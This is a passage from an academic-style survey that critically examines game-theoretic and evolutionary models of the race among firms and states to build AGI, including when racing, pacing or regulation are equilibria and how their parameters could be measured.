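Armstrong's model has no outcome worse than zero and doesn't assign a value to a world in which nobody builds the AI, so it can't describe a developer that would rather the technology did not exist but builds it anyway. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model that can describe such a developer. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

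In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, AGI is so risky that its expected value to the firm is negative, yet the firms still race.

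An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm values a safe win at 10, a rival's safe win at 0 and doom at −20, and AGI leads to doom 40 per cent of the time. Building AGI is then worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ to the firm. If a rival builds it instead, at the same risk, the expected value to the firm is −8. The firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, which is worth 0, but if a rival is going to build it just as dangerously, the firm would rather win. Dziuda gives much the same explanation in an article from her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026).

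More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of doom is opposite above and below the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

The article also claims that its model helps explain why some heads of AI companies publicly warn about advanced AI while pushing hard to build it, and why they call for regulation while investing billions. This explanation has an advantage over explanations of a future disaster because the warnings and investment have already happened and are easy to document.

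It is much harder to show that the model's cause is present. A developer can believe that AI is risky and still expect to gain by building it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. At 10 per cent, building AGI has negative expected value only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. An executive who thinks it is five times as bad would build AGI simply because the expected value looks positive.

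Another explanation is that an executive may believe their own company is more careful than its rivals, so that winning would make the world safer. Calls for regulation might also be self-serving. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* mentions the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Bueno de Mesquita claims only that firms may "in some circumstances" support common rules because the rules relieve pressure to sacrifice safety. This is a how-possibly explanation, and it adds a motive that an observer might otherwise have missed. Choosing it over the others would require evidence about what executives expected to gain from AGI and what they thought would happen if they stopped.

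### A model of the policy debate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is a report from the research organisation RAND whose stated purpose is instead to represent the policy debate in a "mathematically neutral" way. Because it primarily represents an argument, it is fair to judge it by whether it captures what people on each side disagree about.

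Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it receives $A$ while the other receives $B$. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the cautious country develops it with probability $x$, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose $c$, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

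When its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates gains $(0.5 - x)(A - B)$ from its better chance of being first and loses $c$. If the gain is larger than $c$, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, which is the assurance game or stag hunt described earlier. For example, if $A = 12$, $B = 2$ and $x = 0.3$, the gain is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when $c = 1$ and a coordination game when $c = 3$.

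Someone who thinks that AGI will bring a lasting military advantage is claiming that $A - B$ is large, and someone who fears losing control of AGI is claiming that $c$ is large. They could both accept the formula and disagree only about the values of its terms.

The fixed cost matters more when one country has already accelerated. In the report's payoff tables, both countries then incur the full cost $c$, even if the cautious country is first. The second country therefore adds no danger by accelerating too, so it always should. If the cost instead arose only when an accelerating country was first, as in Armstrong's model, caution would be the best choice whatever the rival did once $c$ exceeded $(0.5-x)(A-B)/x$, or about 6.7 with the numbers above. Abraham and colleagues write that in all of their games a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. That result depends on how they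 assign the cost, and they list the fixed cost among the assumptions that future work could change.

The report also has a version in which countries choose a pace for each round until AGI arrives and earn interim returns along the way. With probability $p$, a round ends without AGI. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\right] < C - F,$$

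where $C$ is the interim return per round when both are cautious and $F$ is the return to a country that accelerates alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where the bracket equals 1, a 90 per cent chance that each round ends without AGI means that $C$ must exceed $F$ by more than 0.11. That is a demanding condition, since a country that accelerates alone might well earn more in the meantime. Caution is easier to sustain if countries can punish an acceleration by accelerating for ever after. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, it is then enough that mutual caution pays better in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

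Abraham and her co-authors criticise Armstrong's model for not accounting for the incentives behind players' investment decisions. This is partly fair, because the teams' capabilities in his model come from chance and not from investment. But the teams do have incentives, since enmity measures what they lose when a rival wins. RAND did not estimate the incentives in its own model either. Even so, the report says its model suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. This claim about the world would need evidence that $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ is larger than $c$, or at least that governments believe it is.

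### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma usually start from how much a developer could lose by stopping. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that falling months behind could mean staying behind permanently, so any arms control agreement would be unstable. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can build a nuclear weapon without using it and retaliate if attacked, but would have no time to respond if it learned that a rival had secretly built a working AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing in the same way, as a game in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, then argues against it.

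*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports this position with a formal model. The catastrophe in the model harms every player, so the same term appears in all of their payoffs and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. The risk of catastrophe therefore does not deter them, however severe the catastrophe would be.

The essay's reply is that the risk doesn't cancel if the other side has stopped. Let $W$ be the value of winning with a safe AI, and suppose that losing to a rival's safe AI is exactly as bad as winning is good. Let $D$ be how bad doom is and $p$ its probability if anyone builds. One side's expected payoffs are then:

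| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | $0$ | $-(1-p)W - pD$ |
| Build | $(1-p)W - pD$ | $-pD$ |

If the rival builds, $-pD$ is the same whether one builds or pauses, so building is better. If the rival pauses, building creates the risk, so it is worthwhile only if $p$ is below $W/(W+D)$. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. Ash had suggested that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent, but that would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

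Each side is therefore right about one column of the table. Cancellation explains why a developer would keep building if it expected its rival to build, and the essay explains why the same developer might stop if it were sure the rival had stopped.

The essay also correctly notes that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, but how bad it is does affect how much trust a pause requires. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of doom is 20 per cent, pausing is the better choice for a player who is more than 44 per cent sure that the rival will pause. If the chance of doom is 12 per cent, just above the crossover, the player has to be 81 per cent sure. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence required at a 20 per cent chance of doom rises from 44 to 71 per cent. Aschenbrenner and Ash could thus accept that the game is a stag hunt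 and still expect an agreement to fail.

Using one value of $p$ throughout also conflicts with a central assumption of *Against racing to AGI*, that racing adds to the danger because hurried developers have less time for caution. Suppose doom has a 20 per cent chance if both sides build and only 5 per cent if one builds alone, with $W = 1$ and $D = 9$. Building alone is then worth 0.5, mutual pausing 0, pausing while the rival builds −1.4, and mutual building −1.8. The game is now chicken, rather than a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because each side would like to build alone but would rather pause than have both build. Verification alone would not secure a joint pause, since each side would be tempted to build once it knew the other had paused. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but in their model racing against a country that has already accelerated adds no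 risk.

The leader and the laggard in a race may face different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models these two sides and varies the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about the technology. It finds four situations, which a column in The New Indian Express describes in plain terms. Both sides pause in the first and race in the second. In the third, both would prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. According to the paper, the first two match what Armstrong and his co-authors found, and the other two are new. The column places Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing AI development in the fourth situation, because he wants to slow down at home while using export controls to keep China behind. In the model, according to the column, this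 situation ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the players' values, the probabilities and who is playing. Anyone who uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why a company did not slow down would have to show that the company would have kept going even if it had been certain that its rivals had stopped.

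### What could be measured

The definition of enmity suggests a way to measure it. A team values a rival's safe win at $1-e$, and it values its own win at $q$ if that win has probability $q$ of being safe. The two values are equal when $q = 1-e$, so the risk of disaster is $e$. Enmity is therefore the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win itself rather than let a rival win safely. In principle, a researcher could ask executives or officials for that number.

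*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) speculates that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If they would accept exactly 10 per cent, enmity is 0.1, and with $\mu = 2$ the risk of disaster in Armstrong's two-team model is about 5 per cent, compared with 42 per cent when enmity is 1. The model's estimate of the risk therefore depends heavily on which of these values is closer to real enmity.

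The answers might be unreliable, since few executives would want to admit to a high number and colleagues at the same company may disagree. Public statements are even weaker evidence. The New Indian Express column quotes Donald Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" and treats it as setting the winner's advantage to its maximum, but one cannot infer from a slogan what risk a president would accept. It would be circular to infer enmity from how fast a developer moves and then use enmity to explain the speed.

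A better approach would be to look for something that changes enmity. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away a share $\tau$ of any enormous profits from AI. In Armstrong's model, the clause multiplies enmity by $(1-\tau)/(1-\tau e_{wc})$, where $e_{wc}$ measures how bad a team thinks the donation is compared with a disaster. If teams value the donations as highly as their own profits, $e_{wc} = 0$ and a promise of half the profits halves enmity. If they value donations less than profits, the clause also makes the prize less valuable, but by the same factor for winners and losers, so this doesn't affect the safety they choose. Within the model, the clause is almost exactly the kind of intervention that Woodward's account of explanation requires. In reality, the developers that signed might already be more careful, so an investigator would have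 to compare each developer's conduct before and after signing, when its lead was similar.

Other quantities are easier to observe. An investigator could estimate a developer's lead from how many months its rivals take to match its systems, and could ask engineers how much time safety work adds. Together these would give a rough value for $\Delta$. The probability of disaster at a given level of safety cannot be estimated from past cases, because there have been no disasters.

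The intensity of competition is also hard to observe directly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) represents it by how much a small lead improves a company's chance of winning the prize. Gan assumes that three racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then chooses the value that produces this share in the model. The value is therefore an estimate of how strong competition would have to be if the assumption were true.

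The advantage of cheating on an agreement may be the easiest to study. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that the first country to break an agreement has about an even chance of winning if others detect the violation quickly, but may have a much better chance if it can build a lead in secret. Engineers could test how quickly monitoring equipment detects a violation. In RAND's model, faster detection would raise $x$ towards one half. With $A - B = 10$ and a cost of 1, raising $x$ from 0.3 to 0.45 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 2 to 0.5 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Verification can therefore help even in a prisoner's dilemma if it also shrinks the cheater's head start. But early detection does this only if the rival then reacts, and a model in which each country chooses once can represent that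 reaction only as a different value of $x$.

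## Models in which developers respond to each other over time

A developer that discovers a rival's secret project can speed up in response, and the rival may hold back because it expects this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* centers on these reactions. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote it in September 2026, soon after the heads of several American AI companies called for pacing. Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

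### A race against a moving safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability $A_i$ is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds 1 to it. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1. Both firms face a hazard only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard is the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs if none has occurred yet, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until the threshold catches up.

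Before any disaster, firm $i$ earns profits at the rate $\exp(\alpha A_i - \beta A_j)$, with $\alpha > \beta > 0$. Its own progress makes its profits grow at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at rate $\beta$. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha - \beta$. Both firms discount future profits at rate $r$.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move with it at speed $g$. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. When one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up and the leader chooses its best speed.

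To see when pacing pays, take two firms that are level and exactly on the threshold, and let the hazard above it be a constant $\lambda$. A stream of profits that grows at rate $k$ is worth $1/(r-k)$ times its current level. Pacing makes profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ with no danger. Racing makes them grow at $\alpha-\beta$, but the hazard works like extra discounting, because later profits arrive only if there has been no disaster. The two values are therefore

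$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}.$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both slow down from 1 to $g$.

Suppose that, per year, $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$, $r = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.09$, and that safety advances at half of full speed. These numbers are adapted from one of the paper's examples. Pacing is worth 4 years of current profits, and racing is worth about 3.45. If both firms race, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 59 per cent. Pacing would be worth at least as much as racing at any hazard of 0.05 or more.

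### Why racing can persist

Both firms in the example would be better off pacing, but racing is an equilibrium too. Suppose A expects B to race whatever happens. If the two are level, A gains no safety by slowing down, because B will pass the threshold anyway. If A is ahead and on the threshold, slowing down keeps both firms safe, but only until B catches up. In the meantime, A gives up profit growth of $(1-g)\alpha$, and B's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the hazard is above $(1-g)\alpha$, which is 0.10 here. With a one-year lead, A gets 3.45 if it races throughout and 3.40 if it paces for the two years B needs to catch up and then races.

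The paper requires an equilibrium to hold from every starting position, including those the firms would never reach if they followed it. This gives three regions:

| Yearly hazard in the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.10 | Pacing only |

The middle region has width $(1-g)\beta$, the profit growth a firm recovers when its rival slows down as well. If a rival's progress did not reduce a firm's profits, the middle region would disappear.

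"Pacing only" is a weaker result than it sounds, because it rules out only the profile in which firms race from every position. Firms that follow the pacing profile still race when safety is too far behind. At a hazard of 0.12, two firms that are level with each other and start more than about eleven months of full-speed work above the threshold race forever, because they would lose too much by waiting. More trust between them would not change this. Explaining a real race with this model therefore requires knowing how far AI capabilities are ahead of what safety research can handle, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

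### Hurrying compared with what?

At a hazard of 0.04, racing is worth 4.17 years of profits and pacing is still worth 4. Two firms that are level and set a common speed together would therefore choose to race, even with a 33 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. They would race because they count only their own lost profits, not because of rivalry. According to the paper, firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to pace.

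Rivalry can make a developer more careful than it would be alone. Suppose the hazard is again 0.09 and B stops for good at its current capability. A's profits then grow at the full rate $\alpha$ when it races, so racing is worth 5.26 years of current profits and pacing is worth 5. A would therefore race, though it might have paced if B had remained active.

That result depends heavily on the assumed profit function, in which progress is worth less to each firm when both advance. It doesn't hold in every model of this kind. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If the firms are known to be rational and can observe each other perfectly, they never stop earlier than a monopolist would.

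### When payoffs leave the outcome open

In the middle region, firms can either race or pace under the same profits, hazard and speed of safety research, so these factors alone can't explain why two firms raced. The explanation needs another fact, such as what each firm expected the other to do.

Firms' shared history can affect whether they pace or race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version with the same threat as RAND's multi-round game: after any departure from pacing, both firms race forever. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium at these hazard levels. It is less effective if firms can hide their progress, since a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Two pairs of firms with identical payoffs could therefore behave differently because a firm in one pair once broke a promise.

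One could object that a model compatible with both outcomes doesn't explain either. A modeller can always see what happened and then say that the firms must have expected it. This is circular in the same way as explaining cooperation in a laboratory prisoner's dilemma by unusual preferences inferred from that cooperation.

The objection is right about anyone who infers expectations from conduct, but it is too strong as a criticism of the model. The model can explain why neither firm leaves a race once both are in it, without explaining how they got there. Similarly, the benefit of driving on the same side as everyone else is a good explanation of why British drivers don't keep to the right, even though it doesn't explain why Britain settled on the left.

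The model also predicts when expectations should matter. If two level firms on the threshold face a hazard of 0.09, convincing each that the other will pace should change what they do, but at a hazard of 0.04 it should not. An investigator with independent evidence of what executives believed about their rivals could check this. Without such evidence, the model offers a how-possibly explanation of both racing and restraint.

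Multiple equilibria also weaken the model's comparative statics. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms never shrink the range in which pacing is an equilibrium or widen the range in which racing is. But if the hazard rises from 0.06 to 0.09, both pacing and racing remain equilibria, so the model doesn't imply any change in behaviour. A change in the speed of safety research can eliminate one of these equilibria if it moves a boundary far enough. Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper boundary to 0.08, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.09.

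Even this depends on the shape of the hazard, and nobody knows which of two shapes is more realistic. If the hazard is constant, both boundaries fall towards zero as safety research approaches full speed. If it instead starts at zero and grows steadily with distance above the threshold, the boundaries stay above zero, and a racing equilibrium can persist no matter how close safety research comes to full speed.

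*Racing to Ruin* partly supplies the missing beliefs. In its model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, the probability that two rational firms race forever falls towards zero with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Measuring trust would therefore settle some cases, but in the intermediate ones an investigator would still need to know what each firm expected a rational rival to do.

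A modeller can also pick one equilibrium and study that. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, does this openly. In its model, two states decide when to deploy a dangerous technology and how powerful a version to use, and the draft analyses the equilibrium with the lowest risk of disaster. It finds that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example, losing to the rival is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. If deploying the most powerful version available has an 18 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind holds back. If safety research cuts that chance to 16 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both states always to deploy the most powerful version they can.

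The improvement increases the danger if the states started in the cautious equilibrium, but makes each deployment safer if they were already deploying at full power. Stafford and colleagues report that the choice of equilibrium matters most when the incentives to cut corners are moderate, because each state then holds back only if it expects the other to. Using this result to explain why a real safety improvement increased the danger would require evidence that the rivals had been holding back before it.

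### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a pact in which a lagging state does no research. In return, the leading state hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the pact, they go back to competing permanently. The draft compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

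Paying the laggard to stay out would work less well, because once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the deal.

In one example, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. This happens when the final prize is large and ordinary advances are valuable enough that the laggard would never give up by itself. In Armstrong's model a longer lead makes the leader more careful, whereas here it can end cooperation. Both models could be right, because they are about different choices. But a study that only compared the size of leads with the amount of racing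 might find no pattern even if both mechanisms operated.

A suitable gap alone doesn't explain why two states made a pact, because the same states at the same gap will compete if they ignore each other's past conduct.

### Racing despite expecting ruin

David Tan makes the bolder explanatory claim in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that his model "resolves a genuine puzzle" about why the United States and China have sped up their AI research while experts warn of catastrophe. This is puzzling because investors normally have reason to delay an irreversible investment when its results are very uncertain.

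Two identical states are close to being able to deploy AGI. It is worth $V$ to whoever deploys it first, and deploying it costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ it is safe, and otherwise each state loses $D$. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

$$\text{first: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{second: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The loss $D$ cancels, so going first is better whenever $V$ is above $I/\pi$. But going first has a positive expected value only when $V$ is above $(I + (1-\pi)D)/\pi$. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

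For example, let $V = 4$, $\pi = 0.8$, $I = 1$ and $D = 20$. Going first is worth −1.8 and going second is worth −4, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. If $D$ doubles to 40, the payoffs fall to −5.8 and −8, but going first is still better by 2.2. The top of the suicide region rises from 6.25 to 11.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which a state would deploy at an expected loss.

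Tan describes a game in continuous time but acknowledges that the result comes from a single comparison at the moment of deployment. As noted above, the loss cancels only against a rival that builds. Tan therefore assumes that each state expects its rival to build, which Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves open, and his model can't explain how either state came to expect this. The same assumption is common in policy debate. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the game-theoretic paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quotes and disputes the American Enterprise Institute's view that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

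Tan lists the two identical players as one limitation of his model, but argues that the loss from a catastrophe would still cancel with more players. He seems right. The loss would cancel even if a catastrophe were worse for one state than for the other, because each state compares two outcomes that both include its own loss. But it cancels only if the risk is the same whichever state deploys, and this assumption is much harder to defend.

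In Tan's model, safety improves with research time. If the rival needs another year, by which time $\pi$ will have risen to 0.9, going second is worth −2 when $D$ is 20 and −4 when $D$ is 40. Deploying now is worth −1.8 and −5.8 respectively. The state therefore deploys now when $D$ is 20 and waits when $D$ is 40, so the size of the catastrophe does affect its decision. Tan's own extension shows the opposite effect. A state that believes it is safer than its rival gains an extra $D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$ by going first, so a larger $D$ gives it more reason to hurry.

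Tan also accepts that a leader would stop worrying about being overtaken if it could verify that its rival was far from ready. His result therefore applies to rivals that are both close to deploying, and he warns that a state might rush out an unsafe system if it sees the other about to deploy. His payoffs leave out another possible benefit of waiting, which is learning from rivals' experiments. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause premature deployment but can also make firms delay for this reason.

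The evidence for the explanation is thin. Tan marks the present race inside the suicide region on a diagram, but he doesn't estimate $V$, $\pi$ or $D$. He cites the resignations of safety researchers at OpenAI in 2024 and the closure of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI. These events happened within one company, but the players in his model are states. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a policy version of the argument, claims that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The explanation would need evidence that both governments believe this, since a government that simply expected to gain from AGI would accelerate too.

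### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself. It might convince states that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the size of that loss cancels out in the model. He thinks a limited disaster would help only if it led to new rules, such as liability for unsafe deployment or an agreement to share the winner's gains.

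A disaster could also convince states that their systems are less likely to be safe, which does matter in his formula. A state that values AGI at 2 deploys when $\pi = 0.8$, because $I/\pi$ is 1.25. If the disaster lowers its estimate of $\pi$ to 0.4, $I/\pi$ rises to 2.5 and the state no longer wants to go first. The prediction therefore follows only if the disaster changes beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be and not about how likely it is.

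Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for a slowdown more readily. In the earlier example, if an accident raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.04 to 0.09, pacing would become an equilibrium, and at 0.12 racing would no longer be one. An accident that changed no laws and left the prize unchanged would help test the two models. If developers slowed down after it, Tan's prediction would be wrong, although his formula could still hold if they had also lowered their estimates of $\pi$. If they kept racing, Fudenberg and Koh's model could still hold too, because racing is still an equilibrium at 0.09. To learn much from either outcome, an investigator would need a record of what developers believed about the risk and about each other before and after the accident.

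## Evolutionary and agent-based models

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can work out the value of every path the race might take. Players in evolutionary models calculate much less. They follow fixed strategies and sometimes copy another player who earns more. Han and colleagues built the best-known race model of this kind. Agent-based models are computer simulations of many players, or agents, each following its own rules. Researchers use them when the players differ too much for formulas to be practical.

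### How unsafe play spreads

In the model by Han and colleagues, two developers race to complete $W$ development steps. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost $c$ and completes one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and completes $s > 1$ steps. They share a market benefit $b$ each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize $B$, which they split if they finish together. In each round, an unsafe developer is found out with probability $p_{fo}$ and then earns nothing that round. A developer that is always unsafe also has a probability $p_r$ of a setback that wipes out all its gains.

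One of the paper's cases sets $W = 100$, $B = 10{,}000$, $b = 4$, $c = 1$, $s = 1.5$, $p_{fo} = 0.5$ and $p_r = 0.6$. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds, so each one's half of the prize is worth 50 a round. Each also gets 2 from the market and pays 1 for safety, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round. The market adds 1.2 on average. It keeps these gains with a probability of only 0.4, so it expects about 60.5. The full set of payoffs per round is:

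| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The model then places 100 players in a population, where each earns its average payoff against the others. From time to time, a player A with payoff $f_A$ compares itself with a player B and copies B's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At $\beta = 0$, a player copies another with probability 0.5. Here $\beta = 0.1$, and a safe player that meets the only unsafe player in the population copies it with probability of about 0.73. An unsafe player that meets the only safe one copies it with probability of about 0.05.

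Players also mutate, meaning they occasionally switch strategy at random. The model assumes mutations are so rare that a new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population is therefore uniform nearly all the time, and the model's output is the share of time the population spends in each uniform state. A frequency of 90 per cent for unsafe play means that all developers are unsafe 90 per cent of the time, not that nine in ten are unsafe at any given time.

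Players can also use a conditional strategy based on Tit-for-Tat, but it barely helps in a short race. By the time a conditional player retaliates, its unsafe rival is ahead and goes on to win the prize.

When the prize is near and $s = 1.5$, a rule against unsafe play would harm the players if the setback risk is below 0.33, help them if it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and be unnecessary if it is above 0.78, where safe play spreads anyway. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

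In the middle region, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of $1 - 1/(2s)$, or about 0.67, and an assurance game above that. At a risk of 0.7, an unsafe developer facing a safe one expects about 45, less than the 51 it would get by being safe, so universal safety is an equilibrium. Unsafe play still tends to take over in the model because safe players do better only when about four in five of the others are safe too. A reliable way to check on rivals could therefore be enough at a risk of 0.7 but not at 0.6, although the paper recommends regulation for both.

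### When regulation does harm

The finding that regulation can do harm has attracted interest because it gives a precise condition for leaving developers unregulated. The harm is to developers, because Han and colleagues define social welfare as the players' average payoff. In one version, a setback also hurts the other developers in the race, but the payoffs never include losses to the public.

It also depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but reach it in two-thirds of the time. At a setback risk of 0.2, each unsafe developer averages 61 a round and each safe one 51, but over the whole race each unsafe developer expects 4,080 and each safe one 5,100. If we compare totals in this example, mutual safety is better for the players at any risk above zero, and there is no region where regulation does harm.

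Payoffs per round are the right measure if a developer can start another equally valuable race as soon as one ends. That might be roughly true of product launches. It is a poor description of a race for one decisive prize, although an impatient developer would still put some value on winning sooner.

The paper also considers a distant prize, where income from the market matters more than winning. It finds that developers can then be too careful and that policymakers should sometimes encourage risk-taking. If nobody monitors unsafe developers, and $b$ and $c$ are as before, unsafe play gives the group a higher payoff when the risk of a setback is below 0.5, but the conditional strategy has the advantage over unsafe play at any risk above 0.25.

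This gap arises because the model assumes that a conditional player facing an unsafe one has no chance of a setback, even though it cuts corners from the second round onwards. If it bore the same risk as its rival, it would have the advantage only when the probability of a setback is above 0.5, which is also the threshold above which safety is better for the group. Without monitoring, the case for encouraging risk-taking would then disappear.

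### A population of five companies

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so it is unclear what the population of 100 represents. Copying is also hard to interpret, because a company can see that a rival launched early and gained customers but may not see which tests the rival skipped. The players in the model compare expected payoffs, which already account for the risk of a setback, whereas a real company would see actual results. In the example above, an unsafe winner that avoided a setback would appear to earn 151 a round rather than its expected 60.5.

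The larger difficulty is that players in the model learn from the outcomes of many races. If the first developer to build a transformative AI ends the race for everyone, there is no later race in which others can copy the winner. The evolutionary part of the model is therefore better at explaining a pattern across many product launches than a future disaster in a single race.

A defender could read the population figuratively, as managers trying out different practices or as any process of trial and error. This defence works well in the prisoner's dilemma part of the middle region, where being unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Players who calculate their best move would also end up unsafe, so it hardly matters whether real companies imitate each other.

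At higher risks it matters a great deal. Applying the paper's copying rule to a population of $Z$ players, with a prize large enough to swamp the other payoffs, safe play has the advantage only if

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{Z-2}{s(3Z-2)}.$$

With $s = 1.5$, the threshold is 0.78 for 100 players, 0.85 for five, and 1 for two. With two players, unsafe play therefore has the advantage at any risk below 1.

Suppose two companies are both safe, the setback risk is 0.9, and one of them starts cutting corners. Its expected payoff falls from 51 to about 15, so a company maximizing its own payoff would go back to being safe. But its rival's payoff falls further, to 1.8. If companies copy whoever earns more, the unsafe company has no reason to switch back, and the safe one has a reason to become unsafe. In a large population, the unsafe company would have a reason to switch back, because the many safe companies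 that rarely meet it would still earn about 51. Whether unsafe play takes over at high risk therefore depends on whether companies try to do well or to do better than their rivals, and the model assumes one of these aims.

A mutation could correspond to a company changing its policy for reasons unrelated to its rivals' success, perhaps because it has a new chief executive. One such change hardly affects the others in a population of 100 players, but with only five companies it changes a fifth of the industry, and a second company might change its policy before the industry had fully adjusted to the first change.

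### Unequal networks and incentives

In the basic model, every player competes with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates populations of 100 to 1,024 players who compete only with their neighbours in a network. Arranging the players on a square grid changes very little, but unsafe play falls markedly in scale-free networks, where most players have a few links and a few players, called hubs, have many.

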